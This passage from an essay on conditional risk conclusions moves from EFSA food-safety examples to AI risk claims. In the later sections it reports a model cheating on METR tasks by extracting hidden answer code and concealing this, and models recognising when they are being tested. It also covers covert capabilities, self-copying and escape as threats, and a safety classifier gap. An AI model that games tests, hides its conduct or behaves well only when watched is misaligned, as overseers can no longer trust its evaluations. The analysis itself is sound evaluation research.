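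If A is exactly 90% probable, the probability of harm ranges from 1.8%, if the harm cannot happen when A is false (0.02 × 0.9), to 11.8%, if the harm is certain when A is false (0.02 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1).

The untested herbal tea belongs in the third row, where 2% is the lowest the risk could be. An official who would restrict the pesticide at any risk above 1% can do so without finding out about the tea. An official who may approve it only at a risk below 5% can't yet tell whether it qualifies, since the true risk could be as low as 2% or as high as 100%. When a false assumption could only raise the risk, a low conditional risk may be enough to justify precautions but not to call a food safe.

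How sure of A would the second official have to be? If the harm is certain whenever A is false, the risk stays within 5% only if

0.02 × P(A) + 1 − P(A) ≤ 0.05

which means that A must be about 97% probable. The requirement is less strict if the harm is not certain when A is false:

| Probability of harm if A is false | How probable A must be to keep the risk within 5% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 50% | 94% |
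| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 5% | Any probability will do |

An official can therefore learn something useful by asking how large the risk would be if the assumption were false, even if nobody can judge whether it is. Assessors who can answer that question should do so before they publish. If the risk is 2% with A true, and they think it would be at most 10% with A false, they can report a risk of at most 10% without any condition.

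### Five safe assumptions

When a conclusion depends on several assumptions, as with the six statements in the climate report that Cooke discusses, the probability that all of them are true can be lower than the probability of each. Suppose there are five assumptions and each is at least 95% probable. The probability that at least one is false could be as high as 5 × 5% = 25%, so the official knows only that the probability of all five being true is at least 75%. If each is exactly 95% probable and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 77%. It reaches 95% only if the five are always true or false together.

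With a conditional risk of 2% and a 75% probability that all the assumptions are true, the overall risk could be as high as 26.5%. The official could be sure it was within 5% only if each of the five assumptions were at least about 99.4% probable.

### When the stated risk is tiny

The formula can also be applied to reports that state no condition. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies it to scientific arguments that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, such as those about the safety of particle colliders. Here A is the assumption that the argument is sound. Scientists who calculate that the probability of catastrophe is one in a billion have given P(X | A), because their calculation cannot allow for the possibility that their own argument is wrong.

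Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Then

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument, so a better calculation based on the same argument would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat risky experiments, cites a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Putting that number into the formula still gives a risk of about one in a million.

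Ord and colleagues support the figure of one flaw in 1,000 with evidence from other fields. One analysis of a biomedical database estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones do. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, although lives depend on getting the dose right. Ord and colleagues think one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk assessors. At that rate, a report with 100 independent calculations has nearly a 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

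Error rates in biomedical papers and hospital doses are a poor guide to how often physicists get a heavily reviewed safety argument wrong, and many mistakes would not affect the conclusion. But the argument based on these rates does not need an accurate figure, because it holds as long as the chance of a serious flaw, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if there is one, is much bigger than one in a billion.

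Ord and colleagues agree that a flaw in an argument could also mean that the true risk is lower than calculated, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, the true risk cannot be much lower. They also argue that, although any argument might be flawed, a second, independent argument can provide reassurance. If each of two arguments has one chance in 1,000 of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, there is only one chance in a million that both are. Two teams that rely on the same physical theory would not get the full benefit, because an error in the theory would undermine both arguments.

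EFSA's general conditionality includes the soundness of the argument, so assessors do not have to mention it. That is reasonable for most food safety questions. In Ord and colleagues' example, the possibility of a flaw might raise a risk of 10% to 10.001%, a difference too small to matter to an official. The possibility of a flaw does matter when the stated risk is tiny and the harm would be enormous. An official in that position should ask how likely the assessors are to have made a mistake.

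### Choosing what to find out

A conditional conclusion can also help an official decide what research to pay for. Take the case where the conditional risk is 2% and A is at least 90% probable, so that the overall risk could be as high as 11.8%. The official has money for one study:

| Study | Result | Highest overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.8% |
| More work on the part already assessed | The conditional risk falls from 2% to 0.02% | 10.0% |
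| An investigation of the assumption | A turns out to be at least 99% probable | 3.0% |

Checking the assumption achieves more than making the conditional risk a hundred times smaller. An official given the 2% without the condition might well pay for the wrong study.

The economist Charles Manski draws a distinction in *Acceptance speech* (2026) that explains why. Some uncertainty comes from small samples and shrinks as researchers collect more data. Other uncertainty comes from missing data or a poor understanding of the situation, and it remains however large the sample gets. Testing 10,000 more bunches of spinach would make the estimate for spinach more precise but would provide no information about the tea.

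The Commission also used EFSA's melamine statement this way in 2008, when it ordered tests of the food whose contamination EFSA had been unable to judge. It could do so because laboratories could test chocolate quickly and cheaply. If an assumption concerns a chemical's effect over a lifetime, the official may have to decide long before anyone can check it.

### Conditions that officials control

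Sometimes an official can make the assumption behind a conditional conclusion true. Hart and colleagues give press officers a model sentence for an assessment that assumes consumers fully follow dietary advice. It includes the caveat that the result would change if they followed the advice only partly. Officials can influence how many people follow it, because they decide how to publicise the advice, whether to print it on labels, and whether to back it up with a legal limit.

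A conditional conclusion separates the scientists' estimate of the risk when people comply from the officials' task of getting them to comply. Suppose the risk is 2% if people comply, and could be as high as 100% if they do not. If a leaflet makes compliance 60% probable, the overall risk could be as high as 41%. If a legal limit makes compliance 97% probable, the overall risk is at most 5%.

EFSA's opinion on bird flu in cows assumes that farms keep cattle and poultry separately, which a government could require them to do.

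However, full compliance is a poor choice of condition, because in a large population it is almost certain to be false. Officials need to know what happens when some people ignore the advice. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who follow it exceed the safe intake, compared with 100 in 1,000 of those who ignore it:

| Share of people who follow the advice | People over the safe intake |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
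| 90% | 11 in 1,000 |
| 70% | 31 in 1,000 |

If one person in ten ignores the advice, the number of people over the safe intake is about 11 times what it would be under full compliance. An official who read only that the result "would change" could not tell how large the change would be. When a condition can be met to different degrees, the assessors should give the result for several of them.

Officials may also mistakenly treat a condition as met because they have issued a rule. A ban on keeping cattle and poultry together makes the panel's assumption true only on farms that obey it, so someone has to inspect the farms to check.

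### Manski's criticism

Manski (2011), in *Policy analysis with incredible certitude*, objects to analysts who make confident policy predictions that rest on critical assumptions they cannot support. He wrote in 1995 that researchers are tempted to do this because the scientific community rewards strong findings and the public rewards simple answers. His Law of Decreasing Credibility, which he stated in 2003, is that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it become stronger. An analyst can always reach a firmer conclusion from the same data by assuming more, but other people then have less reason to believe it.

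*The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) takes its main example from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which tells the US Congress what proposed laws would cost. In 2010 the CBO predicted that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of people and firms would react to the law. The economist Alan Auerbach had suggested in 1996 that for many similar forecasts of tax changes, an honest analyst could have reported half the figure or double it. According to Manski, the media largely accepted the $138 billion as fact. In 2017 the CBO predicted that a Republican bill to repeal part of the reform would save $337 billion. This time it explained in words why the estimate was uncertain, but it still gave no range.

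Manski's criticism applies to conditional conclusions in two ways. First, an official may plan as if the assumption were true. Manski argues that policymakers who do this choose the policy that would be best if the assumption held, and that policy may work badly if it doesn't. They also see no reason to pay for research, or to choose a policy that would work tolerably well either way. For example, an official who accepted that the tea was clean might allow just enough pesticide on spinach to bring people up to the safe limit, leaving no margin for any pesticide in the tea.

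The second concerns the assessors' choice of assumption. EFSA lets them choose any assumption about what they cannot quantify, provided that they state it. "The tea contains none of the pesticide" is a very strong assumption, and the neat figure of 2% depends on it. Manski wants researchers to begin with assumptions weak enough for nearly everyone to accept, and only then to work out what stronger ones would add. For the tea, they would report in this order:

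1. With no assumption about how much pesticide is in the tea, the risk is at least 2% and could be 100%.
2. If the tea is at least 90% likely to be clean, the risk is between 2% and 11.8%.
3. If the tea is clean, the risk is 2%.

An official can go down the list and stop at the last assumption that seems believable. Stirling's plural advice also sets out several assumptions, but Manski's list has the advantage of starting with a line that is true whatever the tea contains. Assessors could easily add such a line to a conditional conclusion, and a reader would then find it hard to mistake the 2% for the whole answer.

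Many of Manski's colleagues think this is impractical. When he presented early results at a conference in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number and an analyst cannot give them a bound. In 2010, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Manski that he expected Congress to be very unhappy with an agency that expressed uncertainty in its official predictions.

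Manski considers several reasons why false certainty might be useful. He finds little evidence that people are generally unable to cope with uncertainty, since people differ a great deal. Treating one assumption as true saves effort, because the official has to consider only one possible world, but the decision may be worse. A shared assumption can also help a group coordinate, as when both parties in Congress argue from the same CBO figure. He accepts that such benefits exist in limited contexts.

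His criticism is much less damaging to assessors who follow EFSA's rule than to the CBO. A panel does not claim more than it knows if it writes "2%, if the tea is clean" and adds that it does not know whether the tea is clean. But this defence works only if readers remember the condition.

### What EFSA learned from asking readers

EFSA has twice asked its audiences what they think of statements about uncertainty. EFSA's *Final report* on the first study, in 2016, describes it as exploratory. The researchers recruited 39 people, including officials, politicians, industry representatives, campaigners and members of the public, and divided them into five focus groups. Everyone read a one-page summary of an assessment of two natural toxins, T-2 and HT-2, and then saw the uncertainty presented in seven ways.

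One was a table of eight sources of uncertainty, each marked "+/−" to show that it could make the risk estimate too high or too low. Hart and colleagues report that two of the nine people in the technical group called the table incomprehensible, and that the members of the public found it confusing and thought the plus and minus signs cancelled each other out. That misreading is worrying for lists of unquantified uncertainties, because a reader who thinks the uncertainties cancel out has in effect assumed that they make no difference. Some of the campaigners mistakenly thought that the existence of uncertainties contradicted EFSA's conclusion of no health concern.

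The second study was an online survey that EFSA ran in six languages for three weeks in February and March 2017. It received 1,913 responses. People ranked three versions of a statement about a toxin by how much each helped them understand the risk. Among the public and the media, 45% chose the version with "about an 80% chance" and 35% the one with "likely". About 96% of all respondents thought information about uncertainty was at least helpful. EFSA and national food authorities had promoted the survey, so it probably attracted people who were already interested in the subject.

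Neither study tested a conditional conclusion. The closest wording was "based on what we know", which appeared in several of the survey's statements, but this phrase is true of every assessment and does not name an assumption. Both studies also relied heavily on asking people which wording they preferred or found clear, but someone can find a conditional sentence clear and still forget the condition by the time they decide.

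### What the wider research can tell officials

Hart and colleagues also reviewed 57 academic papers and found gaps beyond the one on inconclusive assessments. Only four papers reported experiments with the kinds of people EFSA regularly deals with, such as policy advisers and industry associations. Most of the others used students or people recruited in places like shopping centres. Nearly all asked what people thought of the risk after reading a message, and only one explicitly asked them what the message had said.

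Their advice on inconclusive assessments therefore comes from reasoning alone. They want press officers to write clearly that the assessors could not reach a conclusion, to avoid any wording that suggests the assessors know more than they do, and to give the reasons even in the shortest version. The advice is sensible, but they had no study of whether an official who reads "cannot conclude" takes it to mean that a product is probably safe, probably dangerous or neither. Their advice to state assumptions clearly also rests on reasoning.

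Some of the research that Hart and colleagues reviewed suggests that conditional conclusions will cause trouble even for readers who remember the condition. In experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and others, people, including doctors and those with statistical training, did very badly when they had to work out an overall probability from conditional ones. They did much better with frequencies. Hart and colleagues decided not to recommend frequencies for expressing uncertainty, partly because EFSA generally gives readers the probability they want directly. An ordinary conclusion does this, but a conditional one leaves the official to work out the overall probability, which is the kind of calculation people did badly in the experiments.

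The case where A is at least 90% probable is easier to follow as a count. Imagine 1,000 situations like this one, with the assumption true in 900 of them. In those 900, the harm happens 18 times. In the other 100, it could happen anywhere from 0 to 100 times. The total is therefore between 18 and 118 in 1,000, or 1.8–11.8%.

Readers may also misunderstand the floor of 2%. In another experiment that Hart and colleagues describe, people who read that an event had "more than" a certain chance mostly guessed a figure just above the stated one, although the wording allowed anything up to 100%. Someone who reads that the risk is "at least 2%" may think of 3%, when the assessors mean that they have no idea how high it could be. Giving the full range, "2–100%", would make this mistake harder, although Hart and colleagues found no study that had compared the two wordings.

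EFSA's own rules sometimes keep the condition out of the main message. Where the law requires an unqualified answer, Hart and colleagues tell press officers to mention uncertainties only in supporting text. EFSA also issues press material for only about one in ten of the 500 or more assessments and reports it publishes each year, so most readers of the others will depend on the abstract. An abstract can also omit the condition, as the flame retardant opinion's did by leaving out the exclusion of cancer.

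Testing whether readers remember a condition would not be hard. Researchers could give officials the same assessment of the spinach, with the assumption about the tea in the main sentence for half of them and in an annex for the rest. A week later they could ask both groups how likely people are to exceed the limit, and count how many in each group answer "2%" without mentioning the assumption.

### Two scenarios that people read as forecasts

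Without such a test, the best evidence comes from well-known cases. These show that some readers drop conditions, but not how many do. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published Report 9, on the new coronavirus. They estimated that the virus would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no measures and people did not change their behaviour. They called this condition unlikely and gave much lower figures for various control policies. Britain went into lockdown a week later.

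The estimate of 510,000 deaths assumed that there would be no lockdown and that people would not choose to stay at home. That condition was never true, so the number of people who actually died cannot show whether the estimate was right, though critics have since cited it as a failed forecast. A better criticism is that people misused the figure to judge what a lockdown would achieve. For that, an official needed to know how many people would die without a lockdown, when many would have stayed at home anyway out of fear. Anyone who credited the lockdown with the whole difference between 510,000 and the actual number of deaths also ignored the second assumption.

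The argument over RCP8.5 has gone on for longer. RCP8.5 is the highest of four greenhouse gas pathways that climate researchers developed for their models, and the number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The developers assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy, but they did not give the pathway a probability. Many later authors still called it "business as usual", which readers could easily take to mean the most likely future if governments did nothing more.

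Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to this label in *Nature* in 2020. They considered RCP8.5 an increasingly implausible worst case because it requires coal use to rise about fivefold by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. They noted that total carbon dioxide emissions up to then were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and argued that the pathway was still the best match for the period to 2050 under existing policies.

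The two sides were partly judging different conditions. Emissions can follow RCP8.5 for 15 years without coal use growing fivefold by 2100, so the close match to date is weak evidence about the end of the century. An engineer designing drains to last until 2045 could reasonably use the pathway even if its later decades are implausible. For a sea wall that must last until 2100, projections based on the pathway depend on an assumption about coal that many energy researchers reject, and the engineer would need to know this before deciding how high to build the wall.

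## How AI risk claims now treat what cannot be quantified

AI developers and the groups that test their models have gaps in their knowledge much like EFSA's. They publish claims about how dangerous a model is, but they cannot be sure how it will behave outside their tests or how well its safeguards will hold up against a determined criminal. EFSA's rule does not apply to them, but it is useful for sorting their claims, because they too can quantify an uncertainty, state an assumption about it or decline to conclude.

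Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic assess their own models and then decide whether to release them. But governments and customers also base decisions on what the companies publish, so they need to know how uncertain it is.

### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

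On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, about Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company wrote that its tests were preliminary and that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical.

In EFSA's terms, this could mean either that OpenAI had no idea how likely Astra was to be Critical, or that it had some idea but lacked the practical certainty needed to say that Astra was not. The second reading fits better. OpenAI gave Astra's strong test results and experts' views as its reasons, so it had evidence that pointed one way. It had also been willing to place earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High rather than Critical.

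The wording still leaves the probability almost completely open. If OpenAI wanted to be 95% sure that a model was below Critical before saying so, "cannot rule out" would be correct whether the probability that Astra was Critical was 6% or 90%. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company now believed Astra did. The wording got firmer each time, but readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's probability rose from 10% to 60% or from 80% to 99%.

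OpenAI had collected more evidence by September. Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

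This is strong evidence of skill, but whether it meets OpenAI's threshold depends partly on what the threshold means. It requires attacks on "many" critical systems but does not say how many, so the question fails EFSA's betting test. Some of the uncertainty in August may have come from this wording, and OpenAI could have removed that uncertainty by writing "at least five systems from this list", but not by more testing.

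OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI did not need a probability to decide this because the measures, like the Commission's tests of Chinese chocolate, made sense across a wide range of probabilities. But a bank deciding whether to replace its old software before Astra came out would have had good reason to ask whether the probability was nearer 6% or 90%.

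When it announced the September finding, OpenAI also wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. As the decision-maker, OpenAI is entitled to judge what is sufficient, but readers cannot separate how probable it thinks severe harm is from how much risk it is willing to accept. The closest figure it gives to a probability of severe harm is Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% in tests designed to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The probability of harm also depends on how often criminals try and whether OpenAI's other safeguards stop them.

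### Three answers from METR

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

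| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Much of the difference between the rows comes from asking different questions, rather than from uncertainty that METR could not quantify.

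METR has to decide which question it is asking, just as EFSA's assessors have to ask officials what they mean by "safe", and it doesn't need a probability to do so. If it wants to know how long a task the model completes within the rules, cheating counts as failure and the estimate is 11.3 hours. Cheating counts as success only if METR is asking how long a task the model can get past its checks by any means. That second question matters less for judging research ability, because a real research problem has no hidden file with the answer in it.

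One could also ask how long a task the model could complete if it did not cheat. For this question METR is missing data, because nobody knows whether the model would have honestly solved the tasks on which it cheated. Manski's approach handles this problem well. Scoring every cheating attempt as a failure gives roughly the lowest possible answer, and scoring every one as a success gives roughly the highest. The intermediate figure of 71 hours assumes that the model would have done about as well on the tasks where it cheated as on similar tasks where it did not, so it is too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck.

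Choosing a question would not remove all the uncertainty. The interval for the standard method still runs from less than a working day to a full working week. METR may also have missed some cheating. If so, it counted those attempts as successes, and even 11.3 hours is too high. A conditional version of the result would be "about 11.3 hours within the rules, if METR detected all the cheating".

METR nevertheless said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable in principle, but the conclusion depends on OpenAI's scores being a fair guide to what the model can do, and METR gives no probability for it. METR also warns readers not to treat its work as formal oversight,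 because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review.

METR had earlier come closer to a conditional conclusion. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR called the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones, but only for two threats: automated AI research, and models that copy themselves and escape human control. The conclusion depended on there being no risk-relevant changes in the model's design, its training incentives or what it had access to. A reader who learned of such a change would know that the conclusion no longer held.

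### What Anthropic's "low" depends on

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model to describe the model's tests and risks. Anthropic assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Misalignment means a model pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The summary gives no conditions for the rating and refers readers to Anthropic's risk report of August 2026.

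That report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), bases the rating on eight claims. Some of the words in them also appear on EFSA's scale, where they have fixed meanings:

| Anthropic's claim | Meaning on EFSA's scale |
|---|---|
| Models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities | 10–33% |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" | 5–10% |
| Safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | 66–90% |
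| Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Not on the scale |
| Expected harm from known misalignment is "low" | Not on the scale |
| Threat modeling is "sufficient" | Not on the scale |

Covert capabilities would let a model do harm unnoticed. The word "low" also appears in the two claims not in the table. One is about misalignment that someone deliberately builds into a model, and the other is about severe misalignment that appears only in some situations.

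EFSA would ban these words unless Anthropic gave probabilities with them, and the trouble they cause becomes clear if someone tries to use the claims in a calculation. Suppose "very unlikely" means at most 10%, as it does for EFSA, and "somewhat likely" means at least 50%. The probability of a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment is then at most

0.10 × (1 − 0.50) = 5%

Few people would call a 5% chance of catastrophe low. Anthropic did not write its claims for EFSA's scale and may mean a probability thousands of times smaller, but its wording is consistent with either probability.

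Anthropic gives four arguments that such misalignment is "very unlikely", though each alone supports only a weaker conclusion. It considers misalignment "unlikely" based on either its experience with earlier models or its tests of the current ones, and "somewhat unlikely" based on either its experiments with deliberately adversarial training or its knowledge of how it trained these models. But the arguments are not fully independent. Experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed misalignment in them, and the tests of current models rely on much the same ability to notice it. If that ability is worse than Anthropic thinks, both arguments fail.

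Anthropic also lists four limitations. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, might change suddenly as they get bigger, or might recognise tests more often than it believes, and some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. EFSA would recognise these as named sources of uncertainty, most with a direction. In a conditional conclusion, Anthropic would attach them to the rating itself, for example by writing that the risk is low if models do not recognise tests more often than it believes. A customer who reads only the summary of the Opus 5.5 card sees none of them. Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says only in general terms that the company's alignment testing "still has limits".

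In February 2026, Anthropic had given a lower rating to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, putting the risk of sabotage by it at "very low but not negligible". It wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. The whole assessment depends on the second belief, which is an assumption, and Anthropic deserves credit for stating it near the rating. But "not negligible" has the same fault as "negligible", a word EFSA's scientists warn against.

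By September, Anthropic had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Developers had assumed that such tests were isolated from real computer systems, but in 2026 some were not. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported the change as a rise in risk. Both descriptions can be right, because being less sure that a model is safe means giving a higher probability that it is not. If Anthropic had published probabilities instead of verbal ratings, readers could have seen how much the incidents changed its estimate.

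A verbal rating can also stay the same when the evidence behind it changes. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Claude Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of covert capabilities. It did not improve on another such test. Anthropic discussed the results and kept the rating at "low". That rating may well be correct, but the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities is presumably a little weaker than before, and the scale is too coarse to show the change.

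For biological and chemical weapons, the risk rating depends on safeguards. Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help someone with basic training to make a known weapon. It therefore treats the model as if it could, and applies safeguards such as classifiers, programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones. With these in place, it considers the risk "low, but still not negligible". This is close to a conclusion conditional on the safeguards working, and they had already failed once. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company revised its rating for these weapons after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that it had missed for eleven months.

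Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. It holds this view "with some uncertainty" and gives no probability, although it had enough evidence to estimate a rough one. The biologists who tested the model gave it a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic has also declined to draw a conclusion in one case. It tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run a covert influence campaign, and the score fell within the range linked to Anthropic's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become too easy to distinguish between strong models and used simulated people instead of real ones. Those are good reasons for doubt, but a high score on a poor test is still some evidence that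 the model is over the threshold. EFSA would ask whether Anthropic could at least give a lower bound on the probability that it is, such as "more than 20%".

### When a model recognises a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, just as people who know that an inspector is watching may follow rules they normally ignore.

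At least one outside evaluator has declined to give a conclusion for this reason. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. It found no flagrant misalignment, but the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

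This was a sound decision, as a simple formula shows. When a model passes a test, the odds that it is misaligned change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(passes if misaligned) / P(passes if aligned)

If a misaligned model would recognise the test and behave well, it is as likely to pass as an aligned one. The ratio of those two probabilities is then 1, so a pass does not change the odds that the model is misaligned.

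METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, but the reason it gave for distrusting the time horizons it measured was the model's cheating. METR found some reassurance in the fact that OpenAI had caught the model cheating and hiding what it had done, because this suggested that OpenAI would catch worse behaviour too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because such a model could have learned to avoid detection. A test that found little misbehaviour would therefore be hard to interpret unless METR could also check whether the model was hiding something, which METR says requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

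OpenAI reports a result of this kind for Astra, from tasks that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI states clearly that the figures describe behaviour in the test and not in normal use. The result also depends on Astra not having recognised the trap, but OpenAI does not mention that condition alongside the figures.

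Anthropic has tried to measure the problem. It uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. A blogger, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collected the results from its audits:

| Model | Share of audit transcripts where this happened |
|---|---|
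| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic says little or nothing about whether recognising a test makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema complains of the card for Mythos 5.2. Without such an estimate, the worst-case figure is too high to be useful. Suppose an audit of Opus 5.5 found bad behaviour in 1% of transcripts. If the model would otherwise have behaved badly in every transcript where it recognised the test, the true rate could be as high as 37%. Few people would believe that figure, but to give a lower one, Anthropic would have to judge how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

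### Forecasts with a date

Forecasters also attach conditions to dates. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, published expert forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The institute defined AGI as AI that does better than a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert forecast was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

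The experts also judged the condition, and the median probability they gave it was 80%. This makes the forecast much more useful than "2%, if the tea is clean", because a reader can remove the condition:

P(AGI by 2050) ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The result is approximate because the two medians may come from different experts. But someone who reports that experts expect AGI by 2050 drops the condition and presents a probability of about 40% as an even chance or better.

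The AI Futures Project, a research group, forecasts AI progress on the condition that development is as fast as technically feasible. Whether this condition holds depends on what companies and governments choose to do. It did not strictly hold in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. A few weeks' delay makes little difference to a forecast measured in years, but a treaty could make a large one. Slower development can only make the actual dates later than forecast. A government could therefore use the forecast to estimate how soon it might have to be ready, but not to predict what will happen if it intervenes.

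### International reports and rules

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes an approach similar to Stirling's. It describes several plausible courses for AI through 2030, in which progress slows down, continues at its present rate or speeds up sharply. Officials may take the middle course as the forecast, as with the three assumptions about the tea. The report also warns that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

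The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of the most serious risks, but they can use a score such as "moderate", or a pair of labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact", instead of numbers. EFSA would not accept either from its own panels without an underlying probability.

The code also requires companies to leave a safety margin for the limits of their tests and safeguards. The Commission could calculate how much protection its melamine margin gave, but a company that does not know how much its results are distorted when a model recognizes it is being tested has no comparable way to calculate the size of its margin.

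However, the code's requirement on conditions is close to EFSA's rule. A company that reports to the EU's AI Office on why a model's risks are acceptable must describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold. For a rating like Anthropic's "low", these could include the model recognising most tests or a classifier having stopped working. Companies do not have to publish these reports in full, so customers may not know the conditions reported to the AI Office.

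## What an AI risk claim with explicit conditions would say

Several researchers have proposed that AI companies state the assumptions behind their safety claims. Their proposals differ most on what should happen when nobody can say how probable an assumption is.

### What existing proposals require

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes the strictest rule. Companies were already planning to treat a model as safe to release if it failed tests of dangerous skills. The paper points out that this failure is reassuring only if the testers have thought of every way the model could do harm, a model that fails the test could not do the real task, and the testers got the model to do its best. Under the proposed rule, companies would publish and justify these assumptions, and outside experts would review them. Without an adequate justification, the paper says, nobody should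 draw conclusions about the model beyond the tests themselves. It also says development of high-risk systems should stop unless the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

If experts have no idea how probable an assumption is, they cannot judge that it meets this standard, so development would stop. EFSA would leave the decision whether to stop to officials. Barnett and Thiergart think companies may be able to justify the assumptions for misuse by criminals, because testers can learn what criminals know. They see no clear way to justify most of the assumptions for models that cause harm on their own, so their rule could halt work on such models however good the test results were. They give no figure for "very high probability", although 95% and 99.99% would lead to very different decisions.

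Other researchers start from the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that requires the system to be safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Every safety case is therefore conditional on how and where people use the system.

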